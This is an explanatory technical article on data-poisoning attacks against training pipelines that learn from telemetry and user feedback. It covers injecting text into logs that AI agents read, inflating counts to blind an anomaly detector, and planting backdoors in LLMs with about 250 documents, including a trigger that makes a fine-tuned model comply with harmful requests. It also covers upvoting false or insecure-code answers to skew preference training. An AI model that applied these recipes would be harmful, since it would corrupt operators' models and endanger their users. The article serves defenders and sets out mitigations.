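The study is useful for training pipelines mainly because it shows how to find the fields an attacker can influence. An automated tool sent 120 requests to the social network, and 29 log records or other pieces of telemetry contained text the tool had planted. The attacker could put any text in some fields, such as the requested address and the username, but could influence others, such as the network address, only within a fixed set of values.

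Pasquini and colleagues also used the tool for defence. Before deploying an agent, the operator fills every input the tool can find with a unique marker word and searches all stored telemetry for it. Outsiders can write to any field that contains the marker. From then on, a filter replaces the contents of those fields with neutral names such as "User#12" before the agent reads them. The same value always gets the same name, so the agent can still tell that two errors involved one user. When the researchers repeated their attacks with the filter in place, none succeeded.

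An engineer can use the same marker search to fill in the "who sets the value" column of an inventory. The search will miss inputs that nobody thought to test. It also cannot find numbers that an outsider can change by repeating an action, such as a count of failed logins, because a count does not contain the marker. The filter suits fault repair because text from users seldom helps to explain a fault. Filtering is harder in malware detection, since the text an intruder typed may be the best evidence of the intrusion.

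### Comparing the routes

| Route | Cost to the attacker | What the attacker controls | What the attacker must know | Which check stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forge reports to the endpoint | Very low: one server can imitate 1,000 clients | Every field the client normally fills in | The message format, which a proxy reveals | A signature made with a key the attacker cannot reach |
| Alter or take over a genuine client | Low on one's own device; high on other people's, unless a popular SDK carries the code | The client's fields, sent from a real device with a normal history | How the client or its SDK works | Attestation for modified copies; code review for SDKs |
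| Perform misleading actions with a genuine client | Moderate: emulators, or 99 phones and a cart | The behaviour, but not how the client records it | What the operator infers from the behaviour | No check on the message; limits on each sender and independent evidence help |
| Place content where a genuine client will record it | Very low: ordinary requests to a public website | The text in certain fields, and how often events occur | Which actions the client records | Masking those fields, or keeping them out of training |

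The costs for forged reports and misleading actions come mostly from the experiments on Waze and Google Maps and will differ for other products. Attackers can also combine routes, as the install fraudsters did when they relayed forged reports through real phones. If an operator adds signatures, some forgers will probably switch to a genuine client, where each fake sender costs more.

### A worked inventory for a security product

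A hypothetical company sells security software for office laptops. Each laptop reports every process launch, with fields like those recorded by Sysmon, Microsoft's Windows monitoring tool: the full command line, the parent program (which started the new process) and a hash (a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents). The company trains two models. The first is a detector that estimates whether a launch is malicious, which the company retrains every week. The second ranks alerts by urgency, and the company retrains it every night on which alerts customers dismiss.

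| Field | Who sets the value | What checks its honesty | Which model learns from it | Use as a label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop's ID number | The company's server, at installation | A key stored on the laptop | Neither; it groups reports by sender | **Never** |
| Time of launch | The laptop's clock | Comparison with arrival time | Detector, weekly | **Never** |
| File name and location | Whoever saved the file | Nothing | Detector, weekly | **Never** |
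| Publisher, product, description and version | Whoever built the file | Nothing | Detector, weekly | **Never** |
| File hash | Whoever built the file, through its contents | The company's lab, if it has a copy | Detector, weekly; also used to look up the lab's verdict | **Never** |
| Command line | Whoever started the program | Nothing | Detector, weekly | **Never** |
| Parent program | Whoever arranged the launch | Nothing | Detector, weekly | **Never** |
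| Number of laptops with the file | The company, by counting reports | A limit of one count per customer | Detector, weekly | **Never** |
| "False alarm" click | Anyone with the customer's login | The login | Alert ranking, nightly | Only after review |
| Lab verdict on the file | The company's analysts | A second analyst | Detector, weekly | Yes, for the file |

The software may still accurately record a field marked "Nothing" in the table. For example, the laptop may copy a publisher's name perfectly, but *Process creation*, a guide to Sysmon's fields, shows that this name comes from the file's own metadata, so a malware author can set it to "Microsoft Corporation".

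When labelled examples are scarce, engineers can accidentally let malware authors label their own files. An engineer might write a rule that treats any program listing a well-known publisher as harmless, and use the results to train the detector. This turns the publisher field, which the program's author fills in, into a label. The field is much safer as an input, because the detector can then learn from the lab's verdicts that a lot of malware also lists Microsoft as its publisher.

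An attacker could also inflate the number of laptops that have a file, even though the company calculates it, because the calculation relies on reports. The attacker could open 500 trial accounts and run the same file on each. Counting each customer only once does not help if every account is a separate customer. A rule that labels widespread files without alerts as harmless would then let the attacker choose the file's label by opening those accounts.

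The hash needs the most care because it connects a launch to a verdict. If the detector's labels come from looking up each hash in the lab's records, someone who forges a report can send the hash of a harmless file with a malicious command line, and the pipeline will label the whole launch harmless. An intruder can get the same result without forgery by doing damage with a legitimate Windows tool, which the lab has correctly judged harmless. The company should therefore apply the verdict only to the file, and label a launch only after an analyst has examined it.

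The alert-ranking model deserves attention first, even though only one row of the table feeds it. Someone with a stolen customer login could dismiss a set of alerts one afternoon and lower the ranking of similar ones by the next morning. The company would have one night to notice, compared with up to a week for an attack on the detector.

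## Estimating how far a few reports can move a model

Once engineers know which fields an attacker can write, they can estimate how many false reports it would take to change what a model does. The number depends on what the pipeline calculates from the reports. Many pipelines start with averages, counts or percentiles, and a few lines of arithmetic give the number for each.

### Averages, counts and thresholds

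Suppose 1,000 laptops report how long a program took to start, and the average is 2 seconds. An attacker adds 10 reports of 200 seconds each. The new average is (1,000 × 2 + 10 × 200) / 1,010, or 3.96 seconds, so about 1% of the reports nearly doubled it. If the poisoned share is p, the honest average is m and every false report has the value v, the average moves by

p × (v − m)

The attacker chooses the value v, so if the pipeline accepts any number, a single report can move the average by any amount. Limiting the allowed values limits this shift. For example, an editor's `accepted` field can only count as 0 or 1. If users accept 300 of 1,000 suggestions and an attacker adds 10 false acceptances, the acceptance rate rises from 30% to 30.7%. With a poisoned share of 1%, the attacker can move this rate by at most one percentage point.

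A median, the middle value in a sorted list, resists extreme values better than a mean does. Adding ten huge start times to 1,000 honest ones shifts the median by five places in the list, which barely changes its value if the honest values lie close together. But an attacker who sends more than half the reports can set the median to anything.

The effect of false reports on a program's launch count depends on how many genuine launches the program has, not on the size of the whole dataset. Fifty false launches add 50 to the count whether the pipeline holds a thousand reports or a billion. If the program has 500,000 genuine launches, the change is negligible. If it has two, the attacker supplied 50 of its 52 recorded launches, or 96% of the data about that program, despite controlling almost none of the data overall.

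Many detectors also use a percentile as a threshold. Say a detector gives each event a score and flags the lowest 1%. Out of 100,000 events, it flags 1,000. An attacker whose event has the lowest score of all doesn't have to change that score, and can instead add k events that score even lower. The attacker's event escapes once the added ones fill the lowest 1% of the enlarged dataset:

k ≥ 0.01 × (100,000 + k), which gives k ≥ 1,011

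The attacker therefore needs a poisoned share about equal to the percentile. If the detector flags only the lowest one in 10,000, 11 false events are enough. The band for the rarest and most alarming events is also the one that takes the fewest false events to fill.

### The SHERPA experiment

Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, researchers at the security company F-Secure, tried attacks of this kind on a detector of suspicious process launches, using real telemetry. *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (2020) describes the work, which was part of SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI and data analysis.

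The detector looks for common programs that behave in uncommon ways. Microsoft Word often starts other programs, and many programs start the Windows command prompt, but Word hardly ever starts the command prompt. When it does, someone has probably opened a malicious attachment. A launch that involves a rare program is much weaker evidence, because installers and updates regularly run rare programs.

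Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, the second part of the full project report, give the formula for the score. Without a few small constants that smooth low counts, the score for a parent program A that starts a child program B is

score(A, B) = (pair / total) ÷ ((parent / total) × (child / total)) = (pair × total) / (parent × child)

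Here "pair" is the number of times A started B, "parent" is the number of times A started anything, "child" is the number of times anything started B, and "total" is the number of all launches. If programs started one another at random, A would start B about parent × child / total times. The score is pair divided by this expected number, and a score near zero is suspicious.

For example, suppose that in a million program launches, Word started 2,000 programs and the command prompt was started 5,000 times. We would expect Word to have started the command prompt 10 times. If it did so once, the score is 0.1. An attacker who adds 99 false records of Word starting the command prompt raises the score to about 9.3, using 0.01% of the data.

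The detector then sorts all launches by score and divides them into anomaly categories. The highest-scoring 90% go into category 1. Category 10 runs from the 10th percentile down to the 1st, and category 20 runs from the 1st percentile down to the lowest one in 1,000. The categories continue this way in steps of ten, up to category 90 for the most suspicious launches.

The data came from 247 real clients. Each counted its process launches for 24 hours and sent a table of counts to a central server, which added the tables together. The combined table covered 22,478,835 launches and 41,975 distinct pairs of programs. The average client reported 91,007 launches, but one reported 5,610,402, a quarter of the total. Such differences are normal, since a programmer's computer can launch thousands of short-lived processes while building software.

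The server sent the combined table back to every client because the detector needs it to score new launches. An attacker who controlled one client could therefore read the counts for every pair in the fleet. The researchers simulated an attacker who plans to use a particular rare pair in a break-in and edits one client's table in advance. The attacker has one round to succeed and does not know what the other clients will report in that round.

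#### Reporting the chosen pair more often

The simplest attack raises the count of the pair itself. Kirichenko and colleagues picked ten rare pairs at random and calculated from the current table how many false launches each would need. The exact number worked in only about half the cases, because the honest clients' next reports changed the totals. With 20% more false launches, the attack worked every time.

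Patel (2020) posted a version of the article on F-Secure's blog under the same title, giving the number of false launches needed for two pairs to reach category 1. The first pair is fshoster32.exe, part of F-Secure's own software, starting the Chrome browser. The second, the PostgreSQL database starting a Windows console program, needed about 45 times as many launches. The numbers vary so much because the formula requires a pair to reach a certain multiple of its expected count, which is high when both programs are common.

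#### Reporting negative counts

An attacker can also raise the score by lowering the parent and child counts in the formula's denominator. Honest clients keep reporting those programs, so the researchers had the malicious client report negative launch counts. This worked in 70% of cases when they aimed for category 1 and in 80% when they aimed for category 20. The counts often had to fall by several orders of magnitude, and sometimes the attack overshot, gave the pair a negative score and put it in category 90. The server can easily stop this attack by rejecting any table with a negative count, since real launch counts are never below zero.

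#### Adding unrelated rare events

The third method leaves the chosen pair alone and moves the thresholds, as in the example with 100,000 events. The researchers built the false table in four steps:

1. Take the 100 programs that start others most often and the 100 that other programs start most often, and form all 10,000 combinations.
2. Keep the combinations that score lower than the chosen pair.
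3. For each one, calculate the largest count that still keeps its score below the chosen pair's, and reduce it by 10% to allow for changes in the next round.
4. Add these launches to the malicious client's table.

Common programs suit this attack because their expected counts are so high that dozens of false launches still give a score near zero.

For fshoster32.exe and Chrome, a pair that had occurred once, the method produced 616 combinations and 9,047 false launches, an average of about 15 per combination. These moved the pair from category 50 to category 30. For the pair in which OfficeClickToRun.exe, the Microsoft Office updater, starts the Windows tool rundll32.exe, the method produced 3,258 combinations and 345,466 false launches, which moved the pair from category 40 to category 10.

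These results agree with the percentile arithmetic. In a dataset of 22.5 million launches, an event needs about 2,250 launches below it to reach category 30, about 22,500 for category 20, about 225,000 for category 10, and well over two million for category 1. The figure 9,047 lies between the thresholds for categories 30 and 20, and 345,466 lies between those for categories 10 and 1.

| Chosen pair | What the attacker adds | False launches | Share of all launches | Relative to an average client's day | Category reached or aimed for |
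|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fshoster32.exe, Chrome | Launches of the pair | 410 | 0.002% | 0.5% | 20 |
| fshoster32.exe, Chrome | Launches of the pair | 3,244 | 0.014% | 4% | 1 |
| PostgreSQL, console program | Launches of the pair | 13,683 | 0.06% | 15% | 20 |
| PostgreSQL, console program | Launches of the pair | 145,920 | 0.65% | 160% | 1 |
| fshoster32.exe, Chrome | Unrelated rare launches | 9,047 | 0.04% | 10% | 30 |
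| OfficeClickToRun.exe, rundll32.exe | Unrelated rare launches | 345,466 | 1.5% | 380% | 10 |

For fshoster32.exe and Chrome, an attacker needs more unrelated launches than launches of the pair itself, and they achieve less. But unrelated launches help keep the plan secret, because the pair that will appear in the break-in never appears in the false report. They also make the detector less sensitive to intrusions unrelated to this attacker, because any other pair that scores at least as high as the chosen pair can't end up in a more suspicious category than it.

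#### Why ordinary drift hides the smaller change

When Kirichenko and colleagues plotted all the scores before and after the attack with 9,047 launches, the two curves looked the same. The difference was visible only in a close-up of the region near zero, where the density rose from 0.002 to 0.004. Launches in that region are rare by definition, and a software update on a few laptops or a single employee trying out a new tool can add or remove many of them from one day to the next. An alarm sensitive enough to catch a doubling would also go off on days without an attack, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

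The attack with 345,466 launches made the density near zero 30 times higher, which drift is unlikely to explain. The researchers expect an operator who tracks the thresholds at each retraining to catch the attack. An attacker could hide the launches by splitting them among several clients, so that no single table looked odd, or by using the client that already reported 5.6 million launches a day, but the thresholds would move just as far.

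#### Thirteen times as many clients

A single malicious client could still change the categories of rarely reported pairs when there were more honest clients. Marchal and colleagues repeated the attacks on tables from 3,149 clients, mainly to test defences, and used categories numbered 1 to 10. They chose five pairs that only one to five clients had reported, with 2 to 24 launches each. When one malicious client raised the counts, four pairs reached category 1 and the other reached category 2. With five malicious clients, all five pairs reached category 1. Adding unrelated rare launches moved every pair down two categories.

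The larger fleet did increase the number of false launches the attacker needed. If every count in the formula grows thirteenfold, so does that number, and the pair that needed the most launches ended up with a count of almost 2.7 million. But the server added up the tables without limiting how much one client could report, so the attacker could report the extra launches without adding clients. The extra clients also supplied little honest evidence about the chosen pairs, since most pairs in the data were each reported by fewer than 10 of the 3,149 clients.

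The attacks were simulated on real data, and they assume that the attacker can read the combined table. If the operator kept the table on its own server, an attacker would have to guess the counts. The detector is also simple enough, as a table of counts with thresholds, to predict almost exactly how many reports an attack needs, which nobody can do for a large neural network.

### When the attacker does not choose the labels

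F-Secure's detector uses no labels and treats rarity as the only sign of danger. Correct labels make a detector harder to poison, but an attacker may still be able to exploit them.

The 2008 attack on a spam filter was an early demonstration that a few inputs can move a model. The researchers made the filter useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages. Their messages really were spam, so nobody had to mislabel them. Such a small share was enough because the filter worked by counting words, and one long message can change thousands of counts at once.

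In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) used correctly labeled training data to plant a backdoor in detectors of malicious network traffic. The detectors learn from summaries of connection logs, not the content of messages. A monitoring tool called Zeek logs each connection on its own line, with facts such as its duration and the number of bytes sent. Software then groups the lines into 30-second windows for each computer and port, and calculates totals, minimums and maximums for each group.

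The trigger in this attack is a set of extra connections that the attacker makes alongside ordinary, harmless traffic. This traffic is correctly labeled "benign", and from enough such examples the detector learns to associate the connections with benign traffic. Malware that later makes the same connections can pass as benign.

Most of the work is choosing which connections to insert. Severi and colleagues first find which of the calculated features influence the detector most, either by sending it queries or by analysing data of their own. They then select high values for those features, which is practical because someone on the network can add connections but can't remove the ones that malware needs to make. Finally, they search for real connections that come close to those values and insert them into the harmless traffic.

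They report that the attack works with as little as 0.1% of the training data poisoned, and that it works on both decision trees and neural networks. In a training set of a million windows, 0.1% is 1,000 windows, which a single computer using one port could produce in a little over eight hours.

A real attacker would face obstacles that this figure leaves out. Severi and colleagues gave their attacker a labelled sample of traffic similar to the detector's training data, but a company's internal traffic may be hard to sample. They also stress that poisoning security data is often very difficult, because a change that would fool the model in theory may not match any traffic a computer can send. Their experiments used public datasets, not a company's live pipeline.

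Similar attacks work on files. Severi's doctoral thesis, *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments* (2024), describes backdoors in malware classifiers that learn from the structure of a file. The attacker adds a pattern to harmless programs and lets them circulate until a security company collects them. In the tests of possible defences, poisoned programs made up 1% of the training set, or 6,000 files, and caused high error rates on malware with the same pattern. Distributing that many files by hand would be hard, but an attacker could use a script. The attacker had to know which features of a file the classifier used.

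### Share or absolute number

Researchers usually report how much data an attack needs as a share of the training set. This helps in comparing experiments, but even a small share can do serious damage. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* describes a worst case, in which the attacker starts from a harmful model update of the kind a malicious client could send in federated learning, then constructs training examples that have the same effect. Poisoning as little as 1% of the data this way can reduce a neural network to random guessing. The limit of one percentage point in the acceptance-rate example applies to an average, not to a neural network trained on the same reports.

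Stating an attack's size as a share of the data can also make the attack look harder than it is, because the number of poisoned samples it needs may barely change as the dataset grows. If an attack always needed 0.1% of the data, it would become impractical on a huge dataset, because no one could forge that many samples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

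The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger models got far more clean text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then a run of random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes, and trained each combination of model size, clean data and number of poisoned documents three times, for a total of 72 models.

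One hundred documents did not produce a working backdoor, but 250 did at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so their share fell by a factor of more than 20 without making the backdoor less effective. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

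The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a shorter stage in which developers adapt a finished model to a task. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests, and mixed in examples where it complied if the request ended with a trigger. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the backdoor's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result.

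Some pipelines also turn each submission into several training examples. In the pipeline that *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes, an attacker's 18 submissions can account for up to 1% of a training set of 6,000 examples.

#### How far this carries over to telemetry

A constant number makes most sense when honest data contains no evidence about the behaviour the attacker is targeting. No clean document contains the trigger phrase, so a million more clean documents do not contradict the poisoned ones. The rare pairs in F-Secure's data were similar, because only a handful of honest clients could supply data that contradicted the attacker's. For common inputs, honest reports offset false ones. If 300,000 users reject a kind of suggestion, 250 false acceptances are unlikely to make the model offer it again.

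It helps to calculate the attacker's share of the reports that bear on the target, as well as their share of the whole dataset. Suppose a code editor trains on a million reports per cycle, and only 40 concern a little-used payment library. An attacker with 60 fake clients that each send one report about the library controls 0.006% of the training data but 60% of the data on that library. An engineer who looks only at the share of the whole dataset will underestimate the risk to the library's users.

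The number 250 should not be applied to telemetry. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens of free text, enough for a trigger and a long demonstration of what should follow it. A launch count or a yes-or-no field can't hold either, but the prompts and code that a coding assistant collects can. The training method also matters, because pretraining teaches a model to reproduce the text it receives, including an attacker's, while a reward for accepted suggestions mostly strengthens or weakens what the model already writes. Language models trained on ratings and acceptances therefore pose a somewhat different problem.

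The fine-tuning results are closer to what happens when a company trains on its users' prompts and code, but they come from a single round of training on a fixed dataset. A telemetry operator retrains repeatedly on new reports. In one set of experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text alone. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. New telemetry from honest users might weaken a backdoor in the same way, unless the attacker keeps sending reports.

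Timing may also matter within a round. When many poisoned examples fell into the same training batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned data. If so, an attacker who sends a few reports every hour will affect the model more than one who sends the same number all at once, and will also be harder to notice.

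The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the findings hold for larger models. The researchers also did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later stages that turn a model into a product. They did not test more complicated behaviour either, such as an agent taking a harmful action in particular circumstances, which might take more examples to teach.

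### Poisoning that exposes other people's data

An attacker who can write to a training set can sometimes also learn what other people put into it. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed this for membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership can itself be sensitive. For example, if a model was trained only on data from hacked laptops, membership would reveal which companies were victims.

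The attacker wants the victim's own copy of the record to make as much difference to the model as possible. Adding many copies of the record would backfire, because the model would then memorise it whether or not the victim had contributed it.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a simple classifier that labels an example by a majority vote among the most similar training examples. Suppose five examples vote, and the attacker wants to know whether a certain record, labelled "yes", is in the training data. The attacker adds four copies of the record, two labelled "yes" and two labelled "no", plus a slightly different record labelled "no". If the victim's record is present, it casts the fifth vote and "yes" wins by three to two. If it is absent, the slightly different record casts the fifth vote and "no" wins. The attacker can therefore find out whether the record is in the data with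 one query to the trained model.

Neural networks have no such exact relationship, but the same idea helps. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, eight poisoned examples (0.02% of the training set) aimed at one photograph raised the attacker's chance of detecting that it was in the training data from 7% to 59%. When the photograph was absent, the attacker would wrongly conclude that it was present 0.1% of the time, with or without the poisoning.

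Poisoning can also help an attacker extract a secret from a model's training data. In one experiment, researchers hid a six-digit number in a language model's training text and measured how many guesses an attacker would need to find it. The median was 9,018 guesses without poisoning and 230 with 64 poisoned sentences added. Code that a coding assistant collects can contain passwords and access keys. An attacker with an ordinary account can both send reports and query the model trained on them.

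The attacker must already know either the record to ask about or the form the secret takes. Tramèr and colleagues placed no limits on what the poisoned examples looked like, so a filter might catch some of them. They did not test telemetry. They note that training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, protects honest users even when the dataset contains poisoned examples.

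The researchers also considered an attacker who supplies half of the training data and wants to learn about everyone else's. Poisoning then cut the error rate of membership inference by a factor of eight across all the other records. Two security companies that pooled their telemetry to train a joint detector could face this attack. Using cryptography to hide their datasets from each other during training would not prevent it, because the dishonest company follows the agreed procedure exactly and poisons only the data it contributes.

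## Using ratings, reports and acceptances as training labels

Feedback is the most exposed kind of telemetry because it lets one person choose both the training example and its label. An attacker who poisons a traffic detector with correctly labelled connections chooses only the examples. When a user rates a chatbot's answer, marks an email as "not spam" or accepts a code suggestion, that response becomes the label, and often the same user wrote the prompt, the email or the code around the suggestion. The operator can also rarely prove such a label wrong, because it records an opinion, and two honest people may rate the same answer differently.

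In a study of prompt optimizers, programs that repeatedly rewrite a language model's instructions and use scores to decide what to change, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that manipulated scores did substantially more damage than manipulated queries alone. Prompt optimizers don't change the model's weights, so the result is only indirect evidence about training.

### Spam marked as "not spam"

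Email providers encountered this problem early. A webmail service learns to recognize spam partly from users marking messages as "spam" or "not spam". A spammer with accounts on the service can therefore include them among the thousands of recipients of a message and use each account to mark it "not spam".

In 2010, Microsoft sued a Connecticut spammer over "not spam" votes from phony Hotmail accounts (Virus Bulletin, 2010). One of the spammer's associates had argued that the messages weren't spam, since so many users had moved them out of their junk folders. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) described spammers who used bots to cast such votes from large collections of hijacked accounts, which let them keep sending from the same network addresses for longer. These votes are harder to discount than votes from new accounts, because a hijacked account may have years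 of normal mail in its history.

Gmail has faced the same attack. Bursztein (2018) reports in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is good evidence that attackers think false votes are worth the effort, but Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the attempts let more spam through. Gmail also combines several classifiers with a reputation system, so shifting one classifier would not necessarily get a message into the inbox.

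### False complaints about honest content

Attackers also use feedback to get other people's content penalised, which Bursztein calls feedback weaponization. In 2017, a group from the web forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push it down the rankings in Google's and Apple's stores. Bursztein also reproduces a black-market post about using Google to sabotage a competitor.

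A false "not spam" vote helps the attacker's own content, and it does lasting harm once the filter has learned from it. A false complaint can do harm even without training if the operator automatically removes or demotes content that collects enough complaints. If the complaints later become labels, the model may also learn to penalise similar content from people the attacker did not target.

Bursztein advises operators to check that complaints are authentic and supported by other evidence before penalising anyone. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from fake feedback paid for it. Google has seen many cases of attackers adding fake likes to legitimate content, either to hide their own activity or to get an innocent user punished. A rule that penalises every photo with hundreds of fake likes would therefore punish some innocent users.

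### Upvoting a false answer

Users can rate only what a chatbot writes, so an attacker who wants it to repeat a falsehood must first get it to produce the falsehood. This seems to make a chatbot harder to attack than a spam filter. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes a way around this, in which the attacker prompts the model to choose at random between the falsehood and a harmless response.

The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and reply either that a wag is an animal from the African jungle or that no such species is known. The researchers invented the wag, so the first reply is false. The attacker gives the false reply a thumbs-up and the true reply a thumbs-down. The operator later trains on these ratings along with everyone else's.

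The coin toss helps the attack by keeping the odds of the false sentence near even. The attacker would have nothing to upvote if the model never produced the sentence. If the prompt ordered the model to produce it, the sentence would already be almost certain, and an upvote could hardly make it more likely.

Most of the experiments used a training method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For each rated answer, training tries to reduce this number:

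loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The term r is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model in training to its probability under the original model. The term z measures how far the model has drifted overall, and β is a constant (0.1 in these experiments). The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.

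The two models are identical at the start, so r and z are 0 and the loss is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of an upvoted answer, r becomes 0.69 and, ignoring z, the loss falls to about 0.483. The same change for a downvoted answer would raise the loss to about 0.517. Training therefore makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted answers less likely, whether or not they are true.

The ratings directly affect only what the model writes after the coin-toss prompt, but the attacker needs the change to carry over to the model's answers when people ask an ordinary question. A second version of the attack therefore ends the prompt with such a question, "What is a wag?"

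#### What the experiment found

The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated examples. The simulated attacker supplied 200 of these, and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. The researchers then removed the coin toss and asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about the invented animals.

Before training, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time. This rose to 51% after the basic attack and to 65% after the version with the added question. Guessing between the two statements would give 50%, so the basic attack mostly removed the model's preference for the truth. When the researchers wrote false answers directly into the training data, as an intruder with access to the pipeline could, the rate was 97%. Scores on a short general-knowledge test stayed about the same, so an operator who checked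 only overall ability would not have noticed the change.

The attack also worked on false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. The untrained model already chose the false headline 34% of the time, and the attack raised this to about 81%. The rate was still 73% when 10,000 ordinary examples were mixed in with the poisoned ones. The original version of the paper gives 1,000 poisoned examples for this test, while the extended version gives a ratio of 1 to 100, which would mean only 100. The more cautious figure for planning is 1,000.

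At ten seconds per rating, one person could supply 200 ratings in just over half an hour. But three features of the experiment make it easier than an attack on a commercial chatbot:

- The model was small, and larger ones may respond differently.
- A multiple-choice question puts the false statement in front of the model, while most users type a question and read whatever comes back.
- The attacker supplied 10% of the ratings in the main tests. If a company collects ten million ratings and trains on a random 1% of them, an attacker's 200 ratings shrink to about two.

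#### What the extended version adds

The 2026 version tests the model with open questions, and the false facts mostly did not appear in its answers. Even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned, the model answered from its earlier knowledge. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. The conference poster for *LLM Hypnosis* gives lower rates at high volume, 11% for the invented animals and 8% for the false news. By contrast, false answers written directly into the training data appeared in 93% of open answers. A model that learns a claim only through the coin-toss prompt seems to associate the claim closely with that prompt.

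The attack worked better with insecure code. The researchers upvoted Python code that switched off the check that a website is genuine, which leaves the connection open to eavesdroppers. With the usual 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the trained model wrote the insecure version in 60% of its answers to open coding requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model produce more of something it can already write than to teach it a new fact that contradicts its earlier training. This result is more worrying for a coding assistant, since there is plenty of insecure code for models to learn from.

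The extended version also tests Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a training method that learns from pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. After DPO training, the false statement appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those of KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 65%. The training method seems to matter a good deal, although one experiment with one model can't establish how much.

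Finally, the researchers gave the coin-toss prompt to GPT-5, at the time a much stronger model than Zephyr, and it produced the false sentence 43% of the time. The first half of the attack can therefore work on a capable model. The researchers did not train GPT-5 on ratings, so they did not test the second half.

### When poisoning preferences or rewards is impossible

The theory in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) helps explain when honest ratings protect a model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and "offline" means that the dataset is complete before training begins.) The paper studies an attacker who reverses some comparisons in a DPO dataset, so that the worse answer counts as the preferred one. It assumes a simple model that scores answers by adding up weighted features. In this model, reversing a given comparison pushes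 the weights by the same amount at every stage of training.

The attacker wants training to end at a particular set of weights. At that point the honest comparisons still pull the weights away, and the reversals have to cancel the pull. If the pull has size g and one reversal can cancel at most 2β of it, the attacker needs at least

g / (2β) reversals

With β = 0.1 and a pull of 40, the attacker needs at least 200 reversals. The pull is a sum over all the comparisons, so ten times as many honest comparisons on the same subject make it roughly ten times as large and raise the minimum to 2,000. Honest comparisons on unrelated subjects add little to the pull because they don't oppose the change the attacker wants.

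In earlier theoretical work cited by Yang and colleagues, Nika and colleagues concluded that an attacker who adds new comparisons needs a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. Hillel and colleagues found that the absolute number of poisoned ratings mattered most. These findings seem to conflict, but they may be compatible because the ordinary data in Hillel and colleagues' experiments had little to do with the attacker's target, as in the earlier backdoor experiments on language models.

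Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can succeed. One condition depends on how much the reversals push in the same direction. Suppose each reversal has an effect of size 1. If 100 reversals all push the same way, their combined effect is 100. If each pushes at right angles to all the others, their combined effect is only 10, the square root of 100, which is too little to cancel an opposing effect of 11. A dataset with varied comparisons is therefore hard to attack by reversing labels. But an attacker with fake accounts can write prompts that produce comparisons that all push the same way.

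In a test on 50 real comparisons, reversing seven of them moved the trained model almost exactly to the attacker's target. The researchers had picked a target that seven reversals could reach, so the test confirms that their method finds the right comparisons to reverse, but it doesn't show how many reversals an arbitrary target would take.

A fixed effect also helps the defender, who can calculate it before training. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes removing the K comparisons whose reversal would affect training most, or giving them less weight. The operator has to guess K, an upper limit on the number of reversals, but doesn't need to identify the reversed comparisons. Removal does some harm even when nobody has attacked, because the comparisons with the largest effects are those between very different answers,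 which can also teach the model a lot. The simplest version of the paper's guarantee adds this harm to the effect of any remaining reversals, and the total is always larger than the worst case for ordinary training. The support for the method therefore comes from its experiments, where removal helped most when the attacker had targeted the high-impact comparisons.

#### Rewards instead of comparisons

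Some systems, including Cursor's, learn from numerical rewards while in use. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether an attacker can make such a system adopt a chosen behaviour with little total change to the rewards. The attacker changes the reward only when the system does something other than what the attacker wants. If this can make the chosen behaviour look strictly best in every situation where it matters, the system soon follows it nearly all the time, and the attacker has less and less to change. If it can't, any successful attack has to keep changing rewards at a steady rate for as long as the system runs.

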